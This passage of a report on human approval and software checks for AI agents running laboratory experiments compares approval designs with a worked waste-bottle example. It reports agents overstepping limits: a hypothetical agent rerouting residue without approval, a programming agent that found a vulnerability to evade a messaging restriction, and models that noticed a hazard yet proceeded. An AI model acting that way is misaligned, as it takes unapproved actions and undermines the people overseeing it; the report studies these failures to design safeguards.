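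Clinicians who saw more patients over the year were not clearly less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six new reminders did not steadily decline over the following months. If the pattern holds in laboratories, 40 varied plans might be easier to review than 40 near-copies, and 40 plans that arrived at once might be harder than 40 spread over a week. Ancker and colleagues did not assign the number of alerts at random, so other differences between clinicians could explain part of the pattern.

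Evidence from hospitals points more strongly to volume. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff had deliberately disabled alarms. Unlike plans awaiting approval, those alarms interrupt people at work.

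Radiotherapy is closer to plan review, because clinicians approve complete treatment plans that software has drafted. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* warns about automation bias in this work and cites a study of a computerized diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision and followed the computer's wrong advice in 6 percent of cases. These clinicians had already reached their own answer, which a chemist who starts with the agent's plan may never do.

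Plan-level approval therefore postpones fatigue, which may return when a busy laboratory has many similar plans to review. It does little about rarity or trust, which affect the first plan as well as the fortieth. Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeated alerts. A laboratory could do the same by grouping 40 near-identical plans into one request that shows how they differ and which later steps those differences affect.

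## What happens when the experiment has to depart from the approved plan?

Even a careful reviewer of a plan can approve only what the agent wrote before the run. Once the run starts, fluid lines clog, pumps slow and samples degrade. *Agentic Laboratories of the Future* (2026), a preprint by Le Cong of Stanford University and colleagues, calls real laboratories "exception-heavy" for such reasons.

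Suppose each of the 80 calls in the oxidation screen has an independent 2 percent chance of needing some change. Only about one run in five would then go exactly as approved. If the agent makes the changes itself, the other four runs include steps that nobody approved. If it asks each time, a laboratory that runs 40 screens a day gets about 64 extra requests, which partly restores action-level approval.

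Plan-level approval is weakest when the experiment departs from the plan, because its main advantage is that someone considered all the steps together. A new step at instrument call 63 can interact with any of the 62 calls before it, and nobody has considered that combination.

### A clogged line at call 63

Suppose the chemist reviewing the oxidation screen notices that the solvent rinse and the oxidant residue would both go into waste bottle 2. The agent corrects the plan to send the residue to waste bottle 3, which is empty. The chemist approves the new version and goes home.

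At call 63 the line to bottle 3 clogs and the pump reports an error. Bottle 2 has the same fittings and 235 mL of free space, so the agent changes "waste 3" to "waste 2" and continues. This restores the step that the chemist had removed. The change looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know why the residue had its own bottle, and the plan didn't include the reason.

Cong told the trade magazine GEN that scientists should add a sentence to an agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Under that rule, the agent should have asked for approval, because the plan named bottle 3. If the plan had said only "discard residues", the agent could have treated any bottle as allowed.

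The rule also works only if the agent follows it, and GEN notes that AI systems sometimes exceed their limits. The preprint has a looser rule, which requires human approval for "ambiguous, surprising, or high-consequence steps" and leaves predictable handoffs to software. An agent might not put 10 mL of waste in any of those categories. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent "cannot reliably escalate a thread it does not recognize as off track". It is therefore safer to have separate control software compare each call with the approved plan.

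### What should the software allow?

The strictest rule is to stop at any departure from the approved plan. The software would block the instrument call to bottle 2 before the pump moved, and the chemist would get a phone call.

When the agent stops, a person decides what to do next, but that person may decide badly. A tired chemist who sees "Line to waste 3 blocked. Use waste 2?" may well say yes. The rule also covers only commands. If the line is partly blocked and only 6 of the 10 mL arrive, the pump may still report success, and the agent will not stop because every call matches the plan.

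A second rule allows changes from a list that people approved beforehand, like the four responses available to the PACE-SIMS agent at Oak Ridge. For a clogged line, the list might allow one more attempt at half speed, then a switch to bottle 4, a spare that the laboratory keeps empty for oxidant residue. If that fails too, the agent stops. Under this rule, the run can finish overnight and the residue never mixes with the solvent.

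The wording of such a list needs as much care as the plan. An entry that said "Use another bottle with enough room" would permit bottle 2. Each entry also needs a limit on how often the agent can use it, because repeated attempts to pump against a blockage could burst the tubing. The list helps only with faults that someone foresaw.

Numerical limits need less foresight. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes checks, much like PUDA's, that run before a command reaches the hardware. If a call fails a check, the agent can propose a value within the range. The paper calls this "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety".

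The clogged line shows the difference. Sending the residue to bottle 2 at the approved pump speed would bring the contents of the 250 mL bottle to 25 mL. Every number is within its limit, so the software allows the call.

Limits are better suited to drift, such as a heater that runs a degree too warm. Even then, the software should measure each change from the approved plan, because an agent that can move a temperature by 5 °C from its last setting could be 20 °C away from the plan after four corrections.

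The laboratory could instead require a new approval whenever the purpose, a material or a hazard class changes. This would not stop the reroute if the software compares only the purpose and the materials lists, because the screen still has the same purpose and both liquids were already in the plan. But if the software tracks what each container holds, and the solvent is flammable, it would detect that bottle 2 is about to hold a flammable liquid and an oxidizer together. The rule therefore has to cover new combinations as well as new materials.

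Other departures produce different results:

| Departure | Stop at any departure | Approved list | Numerical limits | New approval for a new purpose, material or hazard class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a failed reading | Stops | Continues if listed | Continues | Continues |
| The agent slows a pump from 5 to 4 mL/min | Stops | Continues if listed | Continues if 4 is within the range | Continues, unless the delay creates a hazard |
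| An oxidant runs out and the agent uses another | Stops | Stops unless the list names the substitute | Continues if the amount is within the range | Stops |
| The agent finds an interesting by-product and starts trying to make more of it | Stops | Stops | Continues if the settings are within range | Stops |

The rule that works best for a failed reading therefore works poorly for a new oxidant. Biologists and chemical engineers have long had procedures for changes to approved work, which treat different kinds of change differently.

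### When does a biosafety committee need to look again?

In the United States, institutions that receive support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA need an institutional biosafety committee. According to an NIH brochure, before changing an approved project, the principal investigator (the scientist in charge) has to determine whether the change needs the committee's review. Changes that need review include a new source of DNA or a new host-vector system (the organism that receives the DNA and the carrier that brings it in).

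Duke University's *IBC response to IRB amendments* covers clinical studies that give people genetic material, such as mRNA vaccines or viral vectors. The study team must go back to the biosafety committee if it changes the material's composition, dose or route into the body, or if it makes major changes in procedure that would affect containment for other people or the environment.

A containment rule of this kind could catch a biological version of the clogged line. Suppose a line carries live engineered bacteria to a bottle of disinfectant, and the agent reroutes them to an ordinary waste bottle. This change involves the same materials but leaves the bacteria alive.

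Duke University also requires an amendment when the principal investigator changes. A laboratory could likewise require one when it replaces its agent's language model, because a different system would then respond to problems such as a clogged line, even though the plan is the same.

NIH has proposed replacing its current guidelines with a broader biosafety policy. The full committee currently can't delegate its review. According to a table of changes from NIH (2026), the draft would let one or more members approve certain lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, including work with well-characterized cell lines. CITI Program, a research training provider, notes that the draft would sort research into review categories by risk.

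The draft would also change who can approve weaker containment. Committees now need NIH's approval before they lower the containment level of any project. Under the draft, they could make that decision themselves for agents in risk group 2, but NIH would still decide on first requests involving the more dangerous groups 3 and 4. NIH set a comment deadline of October 19, 2026, and a later list from Harvard Medical School still describes the policy as a draft.

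Delegated review would be a useful model for laboratories with agents, because it makes review easier without removing it. A technician on the night shift could approve a switch to the empty spare bottle, while only the chemist could approve a new mixture. A committee is too slow to deal with a clogged line. Its procedures suit planned changes, such as a new host organism, which an agent should not make in the middle of a run.

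### What counts as a change in a chemical plant?

Chemical plants have a more detailed procedure called management of change. The US regulation on it, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, applies to large quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of a flammable liquid. It would not cover 10 mL of residue, but the same approach is useful at any scale.

Employers must have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect the process. Before any such change, they have to consider:

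- the technical reason for it
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes needed in the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who must authorize it

For the clogged line, the technical reason is obvious. To answer the question about safety, someone should check what is already in bottle 2. The question about time matters too, because the agent might reuse its edited code the next day, after someone has cleared the line.

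The regulation makes an exception for a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new piece of the same tubing would qualify. Bottle 2 is a harder case because it is physically identical to bottle 3. It satisfies the specification "250 mL glass bottle" but not "250 mL glass bottle for oxidant residue only". A plan for an agent should therefore state what each container is for, which also gives the agent the reason missing from the chemist's correction.

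Not every departure is a change in this sense. Employers must also set safe limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of going outside them. The operating procedures must include steps to correct or avoid such deviations. An operator who follows those steps is presumably carrying out the approved procedure, so no new review is needed.

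In effect, the regulation combines numerical limits with an approved list and requires full review only for changes that go beyond them. It also requires information about the dangers of any foreseeable accidental mixing of materials. In a laboratory with the same requirement, someone would have considered bottle 2 before the line clogged.

### Approving the file that runs

Software can detect a departure from the approved plan only if the plan is exact. An instruction such as "Discard residues" is too vague, so the person should approve the executable file. The software can then store a hash of the file with the approval. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Before the file runs, the software calculates the hash again. If the agent has changed "waste 3" to "waste 2", the two hashes differ and the approval is void.

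The approval also has to cover the versions of anything the file relies on, including helper scripts, default device settings and the approved limits. In Toronto, for example, the injection limit changed in a database after the researcher had approved the campaign. If the file contains the instruction "ask the agent which bottle to use", its hash stays the same whichever bottle the agent picks for the residue, so the file needs to name the bottle or restrict the agent to a short list.

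*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough version for scientific computing, called schema-gated orchestration. A schema is a formal description of what a valid request contains. The language model can discuss ideas freely with the user, but to run anything, it must submit the name and version of a workflow and a value for every required setting. The software then checks the whole workflow before any step starts.

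One example is a workflow that loads a table, trains a model on some of its columns and uses the model to design a material. Each step could pass its own check even if the table didn't contain those columns. Checking the whole workflow reveals the mismatch. If a person or a language model later replaces a step or changes a setting, the software checks the entire plan again.

Strickland and colleagues recommend that a person approve this checked request. In their sample conversation, the user asks for a different way of testing a model, and the system changes one setting, repeats the checks and runs the workflow. That is reasonable because the user requested the change. If an agent changes the waste bottle on its own initiative, however, the laboratory needs a new human decision as well as the check, because an automatic check does not replace a person's approval.

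The proposal is based on interviews with 18 experts, recruited through the customer network of Intellegens, the company where most of the team work. Nobody has yet tested it in a deployed system, and Strickland and colleagues call such a test their most pressing priority. They also point out that the software can run only the tools and workflows in its registry, and that gaps in the registry are most likely in frontier research. If the registry didn't cover a fault, the agent would have to stop and ask.

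An ordinary schema might list bottles 1 to 4 as valid destinations and accept the reroute. A better design, modeled on the check for missing columns, could assign every liquid a type, such as "flammable solvent" or "oxidant residue", and specify which types each bottle accepts. The call to bottle 2 would then fail before the pump moved. Like the materials and waste table, this design depends on a chemist's judgment and complete records.

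A matching file proves only that nothing has changed since the approval. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which describes software for running scientific agents, distinguishes a workflow that fits its schema from one that is scientifically valid. It adds that a protocol written by an agent needs verification itself. If the chemist had missed the shared bottle in the original plan, the software would have preserved the mistake.

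### Approving a repair halfway through

In computing, an agent can repair a workflow before a person approves it. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) describes an agent that sets up particle-collider simulations. If a workflow fails certain checks, the language model gets a limited chance to repair it, and the software then repeats the checks. The user approves the workflow before it runs.

At call 63, by contrast, the instruments have already carried out 62 calls. Running the corrected file from the beginning would repeat them and use more material. The new approval should therefore cover only the last 18 calls, starting from the current contents of every container. Automatic checks on those calls may take seconds, but a person still has to judge the chemistry. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that verification in chemistry and biology still depends heavily on human expertise, partly because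 some actions are irreversible.

The request should highlight the changed call and show what is in bottle 2 and how long the residue can safely stay in its vial. If the residue can stay there until morning, the chemist can refuse the reroute and clear the line the next day.

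## Which combination of approvals lets the fewest hazards through?

For the oxidation screen, a chemist can approve the plan and then approve a few steps again during the run, while software checks every call. A rough calculation shows how much each safeguard adds. Nobody has measured most of the catch rates used here in a laboratory, so some come from Anthropic's test with a programming agent and the rest are assumptions.

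| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards a reviewer catches in calls 1 to 50 | 17% | Borrowed from Anthropic's testers early in a session |
| Hazards a reviewer catches in calls 51 to 80 | 5% | Borrowed from the same testers after 50 or more prompts |
| Hazards a reviewer catches in the whole plan | 40% | Assumed |
| Missed hazards that reach one of five hold points | 80% | Assumed |
| Hazards a reviewer catches at a hold point | 17% | Borrowed from the testers early in a session |
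| Hazards a software check stops | 70% | Assumed |

### Plan, calls and hold points

Suppose a hazard is equally likely at each of the 80 calls. Action-level approval then catches

(50 × 17% + 30 × 5%) / 80 = 12.5%

of the hazards, or one in eight, and 87.5 percent get through. Call 63 comes late in the run, so the reviewer has only a 5 percent chance of stopping it.

Plan-level approval lets fewer hazards through than approval of each instrument call if the plan reviewer catches more than one hazard in eight. If the reviewer catches 40 percent, as assumed here, 60 percent get through. The assumed rate is close to the 38 percent that human experts scored on BioLP-bench, though a chemist who expects the plan to be sound may do worse.

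The chemist can then add five hold points. If 80 percent of the hazards missed in the plan reach one of them, and the chemist catches 17 percent of those, the share that gets through is

0.60 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.17) = 0.52

or 52 percent. Approving the plan and then all 80 calls gives almost the same result, 0.60 × 0.875, or 52.5 percent. Five decisions therefore stop as many hazards as 80, because fatigue lowers the average catch rate over 80 calls to about 74 percent of a fresh reviewer's rate. The five hold points do better if they cover more than 74 percent of the hazards. Five calls picked at random would cover only about 6 percent.

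The software check stops 70 percent of the hazards that get past the people. If it works independently of them, 0.52 × 0.30, or about 16 percent, of all hazards get through.

| Combination | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| Action-level approval | 87.5% |
| Plan-level approval | 60% |
| Plan-level approval, then all 80 calls | 52.5% |
| Plan-level approval with five hold points | 52% |
| Software check alone | 30% |
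| Action-level approval and software check | 26% |
| Plan-level approval and software check | 18% |
| Plan-level approval, five hold points and software check | 16% |

The full combination lets the smallest share of hazards through. Most of the improvement comes from the software check, though the 70 percent figure for that check is an assumption. With the software in place, the hold points reduce that share by only another two or three percentage points.

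The borrowed rates may also be too low. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw the conventional prompt refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved every action blocked 60 percent of the actions that went beyond their instructions. If a laboratory's reviewers caught 45 percent of hazards when approving every call, action-level approval alone would catch more hazards than the assumed plan review. Approving the plan and all 80 calls would let 33 percent of hazards through, compared with 38 percent for approving the plan and five hold points.

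However, half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and 7 of the 18 in Yan's went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People miss more hazards when hazards are rare, so a laboratory's reviewers probably perform more like Anthropic's testers.

### Do people and software miss the same hazards?

The 16 percent figure depends on the software being as likely to stop a hazard that people missed as one they caught. Out of 1,000 hazards, people miss 518. The software stops 70 percent of those, and 155 get through.

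But all 482 hazards that people caught might be among the 700 that the software stops. The reviewers would then add nothing, and 300 hazards, or 30 percent, would get through. Or the software might stop every hazard that people missed, and none would get through. The same catch rates could therefore let through anywhere from 0 to 30 percent of hazards.

In Anthropic's test, the human testers and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of those 116, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

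Some hazards are harder for both people and software to recognize. People and software may also rely on the same faulty information. Suppose a colleague empties a flask of solvent into waste bottle 3 and doesn't record it. The chemist's materials and waste table and the software that checks for incompatible chemicals both still list the bottle as empty, so the chemist and the software both approve adding the oxidant residue to it.

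Several software checks in a row don't necessarily give several chances to stop the same hazard either. In the Toronto system that Liu and colleagues describe, for example, only the agent's software compares a request with the injection budget. If that check fails, the later checks won't block a request for exceeding the budget.

A laboratory can make its checks more independent by basing each one on different evidence. Software can add up what 80 calls put into a bottle, while a person looks at the bottle and its label. It also helps if the model that checks a plan for hazards isn't the one that wrote it.

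### When does action-level approval win?

So far, the calculation has assumed that reviewers could spot every hazard both in the plan and at the call. Let p be the share of hazards visible only in the plan, such as a shared waste bottle that the approval prompt doesn't describe. Let r be the share visible only at run time, such as bubbles in a well. Then

- action-level approval catches 12.5% × (1 − p)
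- plan-level approval catches 40% × (1 − r)

The results for several mixtures are:

| Visible only in the plan | Visible only at run time | Caught by action-level approval | Caught by plan-level approval | Caught by plan-level approval with five hold points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 40% | 48% |
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 40% | 44% |
| 25% | 25% | 9% | 30% | 37% |
| 0% | 50% | 12.5% | 20% | 31% |
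| 0% | 80% | 12.5% | 8% | 21% |
| 0% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% | 14% |

Action-level approval lets fewer hazards through than plan-level approval if more than 69 percent of hazards are visible only at run time and none are visible only in the plan. If 20 percent are visible only in the plan, the threshold rises to 75 percent.

A laboratory could face such a mixture of hazards with a procedure it has run hundreds of times. By then its chemists have probably corrected the mistakes in the plan, and most of the remaining danger comes from clogged lines, worn seals and mislabeled bottles.

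With five hold points, the combination lets the fewest hazards through in every row, though only narrowly in the last. This result assumes that the hold points cover 80 percent of the hazards, which is least plausible for hazards that appear at run time, since a bubble can form at almost any call. If the hold points cover only half of the hazards, action-level approval lets the fewest through once about 89 percent of hazards are visible only at run time.

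A laboratory can let some hold points depend on what happens during the run. At Oak Ridge, the agent stopped and called an operator after two measurements showed a weak signal. Software could likewise require a human decision whenever a temperature, pressure or liquid level differs from its expected value. This would cover some of the faults that nobody can tie to a particular step in advance.

Action-level approval has an advantage with these hazards only if the reviewer can see the equipment as well as the prompt.

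### How much time does each design take?

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median approval took about 16 seconds per call with the conventional prompt, so 80 approvals would take 21 minutes. With a full log of earlier steps, the median was about 39 seconds, and 80 approvals would take 52 minutes.

Planning at Oak Ridge, including the two reviews, took 20 to 30 minutes. Five hold points at 39 seconds each would add a little over three minutes. The chemist would spend a total of 23 to 33 minutes on each run, about as long as 80 quick approvals take. That would catch 48 percent of the hazards instead of 12.5 percent. Most of the work would also come before the run, whereas action-level approval requires someone to be available the whole time the robots are working.

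Reading the full log may be worth the extra seconds at a hold point. Volunteers who had it refused 67.5 percent of unsafe requests. If a chemist refused the same share at the five hold points, 28 percent of hazards would get through both the plan review and the hold points, instead of 52 percent. That estimate is optimistic because unsafe requests were so common in the study. Reading the log at the five hold points would take three minutes, compared with 52 minutes for all 80 calls.

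Reading plans still takes too long for a busy laboratory. Reviewing the plans for 40 screens a day, at 23 minutes each, would take more than 15 hours. A chemist could read each plan in three minutes, but would be unlikely to keep catching 40 percent of the hazards. Nobody has measured how quickly the catch rate falls when reviewers hurry.

### Where should the hold points go?

US employers already have to make a similar choice about which laboratory work needs prior approval. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, the laboratory standard's prior-approval clause covers any procedure, activity or operation that the employer considers hazardous enough to need it, such as one with a potentially explosive chemical. An operation can be a single step, so an employer could use the clause to require a hold point inside an approved procedure.

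The clause leaves the choice of steps to the employer. OSHA's standard *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* describes a chemical hygiene officer as someone with the training or experience to give technical guidance on the employer's safety plan. That officer would be well placed to choose an agent's hold points.

The standard also calls for extra protection with certain carcinogens, reproductive toxins and highly toxic substances. Putting hold points only at steps that use these would be a mistake. The standard defines flammable liquids and oxidizers separately, as physical hazards, so those hold points could easily miss call 63.

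Five features of a step are good reasons for a hold point:

| Reason | Example | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the step, and a mistake would be costly | A robot discards the only plate of patient samples | Whether the data are good enough to do without the samples |
| It could release a lot of energy or a toxic substance | A pump starts to add concentrated oxidant | The speed of the pump and the cooling |
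| It involves living or infectious material | A robot opens a tube of live virus | The containment and the label on the tube |
| The laboratory hasn't used the method before, or not at this scale | An agent tries a new oxidant | The temperature of one vial before the other reactions start |
| Its safety depends on something only a person can see | A robot sends residue to a bottle that people also use | The bottle, its label and any handwritten notes |

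Irreversibility alone is too broad a reason to require approval, because most liquid transfers are irreversible. At call 12, for example, the robot puts solvent rinse into an empty bottle, which is as irreversible as call 63 but does no harm by itself.

Some chemistry departments already use simple questions to decide which reactions need extra care. UBC's *Chemistry Department Hazard Assessment*, from the University of British Columbia, asks whether:

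- the reaction volume is over 500 mL
- any substance is in the highest category for toxicity, or is carcinogenic
- the reaction is under pressure
- any component is pyrophoric (catches fire in air) or in the highest category for flammability
- dimethyl sulfoxide is the solvent
- gas forms in a closed vessel

If every answer is no, a lab coat, gloves and goggles are enough. Software could answer most of these questions from an agent's plan and add a hold point for each yes. For call 63, the laboratory would also need to ask whether the step adds a chemical to a container that already holds a different one.

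A large increase in scale should also trigger a hold point. *Communicating Safety Information 2019* (2022), from the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS), describes an accident at Texas Tech University. Student researchers working with potentially explosive materials scaled up a synthesis about a hundredfold to make enough for all their tests in one batch. They had done no formal hazard evaluation. A student had asked peers for advice, but no policy at any level of the university prompted students to ask the scientist in charge.

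An agent could make the same change by editing one number. The request could look reasonable, since a single batch makes the tests easier to compare. Software can compare each amount with the largest the laboratory has used safely and prompt for approval if the new amount is, say, more than three times as large.

If a laboratory can have only five hold points, it should favor steps that its software can't assess. A person adds little by confirming that a pump speed is within its range, but more by reviewing the first use of a new oxidant, when the software has no earlier temperature data. Choosing hold points this way also makes people and software less likely to miss the same hazards.

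### Rules that only say "ask"

When a laboratory already knows whether it would approve an action, a hold point is a poor substitute for a rule. In Yan's experiment, the agent tried to take 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The participants' instructions required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

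One group had to approve each action. In another, a language model had decided beforehand which actions needed the person's approval. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the group controlled the agent | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
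|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at run time, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

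Participants approved 67 percent of overreaching actions when an "ask" rule prompted them, compared with 40 percent in the group that was asked to approve every action. The experiment can't show why, partly because it compared whole designs that differed in several ways.

Some participants also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, participants judged several sample actions. In the group that wrote rules, 56 prompts concerned overreaching actions that the same person had earlier said the agent should never take, and participants approved 24 of these prompts.

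Reading private information was the clearest case for a firm rule. Choosing "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no required ones. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", and 23 chose "ask", though they didn't know what the agent was going to request.

Writing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40 percent compared with approving everything, but didn't reliably save time because writing the rules also took time. The savings might add up over a longer period.

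These were online participants who didn't work in software and had no money or data at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended, although the result was similar without them. Chemists would probably set firmer rules about chemicals than these participants set for an imaginary inbox.

In a laboratory, an "ask" rule produces a prompt such as "Send residue to waste 2?" If the chemist already knows that oxidant residue must never go into a bottle of flammable solvent, the software should enforce that as a "never" rule. Hold points are more useful for questions that nobody can answer before the run, such as whether the first vial stayed cool.

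### What can software stop without a person?

The simplest automatic protection is an interlock, which prevents an action unless a condition holds. For example, an interlock can stop a centrifuge from spinning while its lid is open. Other protections need no software. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of pressure vessels with relief valves and rupture disks, which work even if the control system fails completely.

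Some experiments happen too fast for a person to intervene. *Safe-SDL* describes a technique that heats materials to more than 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. A reviewer can approve the charge and the sample beforehand, but during the heating pulse only the equipment can limit any damage.

Limits should also be enforced outside the language model's instructions. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer describes a programming agent that wasn't supposed to broadcast messages but spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. The study recommends that separate software intercept risky calls and that each agent have only the access it needs.

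*Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of an operating domain from self-driving cars. A car might have permission to drive itself only on certain roads and in certain weather. For a laboratory, the domain is a set of permitted states, x, which can include temperatures, positions and the contents of containers. The laboratory is inside the domain when every constraint satisfies

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0

One constraint could equal 1 if a bottle holds both a flammable solvent and an oxidizer, and −1 otherwise. Call 63 would make it positive, so the software would block the call.

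For quantities that change gradually, *Safe-SDL* adds a control barrier function, a formula that forces a system to slow down as it approaches a limit. If h is the distance from the limit, the controller requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C, the temperature may rise by at most 2 °C per minute, and at 78 °C by at most 0.2 °C per minute. If the agent asks for more heat, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. This works only if the heater and the cooling are strong enough to control the temperature. It is also the wrong tool for call 63, because the residue needs a different bottle, and a slower pump wouldn't help.

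Before each command, the proposed software locks the equipment, reads its state, simulates the action and tests the result against the limits. Afterwards, it checks whether the expected change happened. If waste bottle 3 stood on a scale, this check would show that only 6 of 10 mL had arrived through a partly blocked line.

In one example from *Safe-SDL*, an agent proposes to inject all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will rise to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and suggests a slower addition. The agent then proposes to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts. The paper presents this as a real intervention but doesn't report how often such checks stop hazards or block safe work, so it provides no figure to replace the assumed 70 percent.

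A simulation like this also needs a figure for how much heat the reaction gives off. For new reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions until experiments provide better data. This is another reason to put a hold point at the first use of a method.

Even complete records can be wrong. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. The error mainly harmed the scientific results, but software that checks for incompatible chemicals would have checked the intended product instead of the by-product.

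### Can another language model look for hazards?

A laboratory could use a separate language model to check the plan for dangerous combinations. The model might catch hazards that no written rule covers, but it could also misjudge unfamiliar chemistry.

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests some of the necessary knowledge with 404 laboratory scenarios, which a language model drafted and human experts checked. In 1,616 questions, the tested model has to identify the hazards in a situation, and in another 1,512 it has to predict what an unsafe action would cause. According to *Safe-SDL*, models frequently miss hazards in this benchmark. The questions are easier than call 63 in one respect, because each scenario puts the relevant facts in one place.

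*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested hazards whose parts are far apart, using office tasks rather than laboratory ones. In one task, a user asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. One page says that the hot tub is at 40 °C, and another says that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each page is harmless by itself, like calls 12 and 63.

Human annotators shown single pages from harmful tasks flagged only 2 of 144. A language model given one of the two decisive pages couldn't distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones either. Given all the pages and room to reason at length, it separated them almost perfectly, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 0 means no separation. A hazard-checking model should therefore see the whole plan and the current contents of every container.

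The same study shows why it is risky to leave the check to the agent that does the work. A more cautious group of models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs, but three of the group's five configurations finished fewer than two-thirds of the harmless tasks. The remaining leading and openly available models, apart from two specialized agents, caused harm in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs. Many identified the conflict before going ahead, including one DeepSeek model that wrote about it in its reasoning in more than 80 percent of its harmful runs and then confirmed the booking anyway.

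A warning message may therefore not be enough to stop an agent at call 63. The control software has to block the call until someone resolves the conflict.

False alarms limit how strict the software can be. Yan also built a language-model filter that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The filter failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced misses to 11 percent but raised wrongful stops to 7 percent. If a chemical filter had the same rates, the oxidation screen would stop for three to six harmless calls in every run, about as many interruptions as the hold points cause.

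Cameras can detect hazards outside the plan. *Chemist Eye* uses an image-interpreting model to check whether people are wearing protective equipment and to watch for fires, including fires near mobile robots with lithium batteries. Such a system could limit the damage after two wastes react, but it wouldn't prevent them from being mixed.

### What will the European rules change?

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from January 20, 2027. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess six higher-risk categories of machinery and components, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

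TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a Model Hardware Standard file could fall under the regulation, because a file that limits a robot arm's speed and angles serves a safety function. That seems plausible, but a fixed speed limit doesn't evolve, so the requirement for outside assessment may not apply to it. A language model that decides when to stop a machine is a harder case, particularly if its developer keeps training it after installation.

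The regulation's section on ergonomics, reproduced by Certifico, directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a work rate set by the machine. A robot that requests 80 approvals at its own pace arguably imposes both on its supervisor. The section doesn't mention approval prompts, so it gives little basis for calling action-level approval illegal, but five hold points fit its principles better.

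Many laboratories may not have to comply directly, because the regulation exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and used temporarily in a laboratory. A rig that a university team builds for one project is more likely to qualify than a commercial liquid-handling robot.

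## What should an agent show before it needs fewer approvals?

A common way to reduce approval requests is to stop asking about whatever the user always approves. The programming agent in *Hedwig* (2026) does something similar. In one test, after a simulated user approved 19 of 20 proposals, the agent began to skip plan approval for work it rated as low-risk, but it still asked when a plan touched security-sensitive files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces a similar threshold, about 95 percent approval without changes, to a practitioner's article that reports no measurement to support it.

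Either rule leads to a promotion, a decision to let an agent work with fewer human approvals. But 19 approvals out of 20 is weak evidence even of what the user wants, because a user who would reject one proposal in five would still approve at least 19 of 20 about 7 percent of the time.

In the oxidation screen, such a rule could let call 63 run without review, because its wording matches calls the chemist has already approved and only the contents of the bottle have changed. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for recording human approvals in language-model workflows, lists this kind of failure, in which software treats different situations as the same and applies an old decision where it doesn't belong. The paper also warns that a log of disagreements between a system and its reviewers is "not a measure of correctness".

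### Whose record is it?

An agent can have a clean record because it proposes few hazards or because its reviewer misses hazards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore treats one person's series of approvals as a measurement of "the reviewer-system pair".

Corrections can also hide an agent's mistakes. In the book's example, a reviewer approves every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100 percent, but the agent would repeat the mistake if it worked alone. Similarly, a chemist might change "waste 2" to "waste 3" before approving a plan, and the run would end without incident. The laboratory should therefore judge the agent's first draft and record every change a person makes to it.

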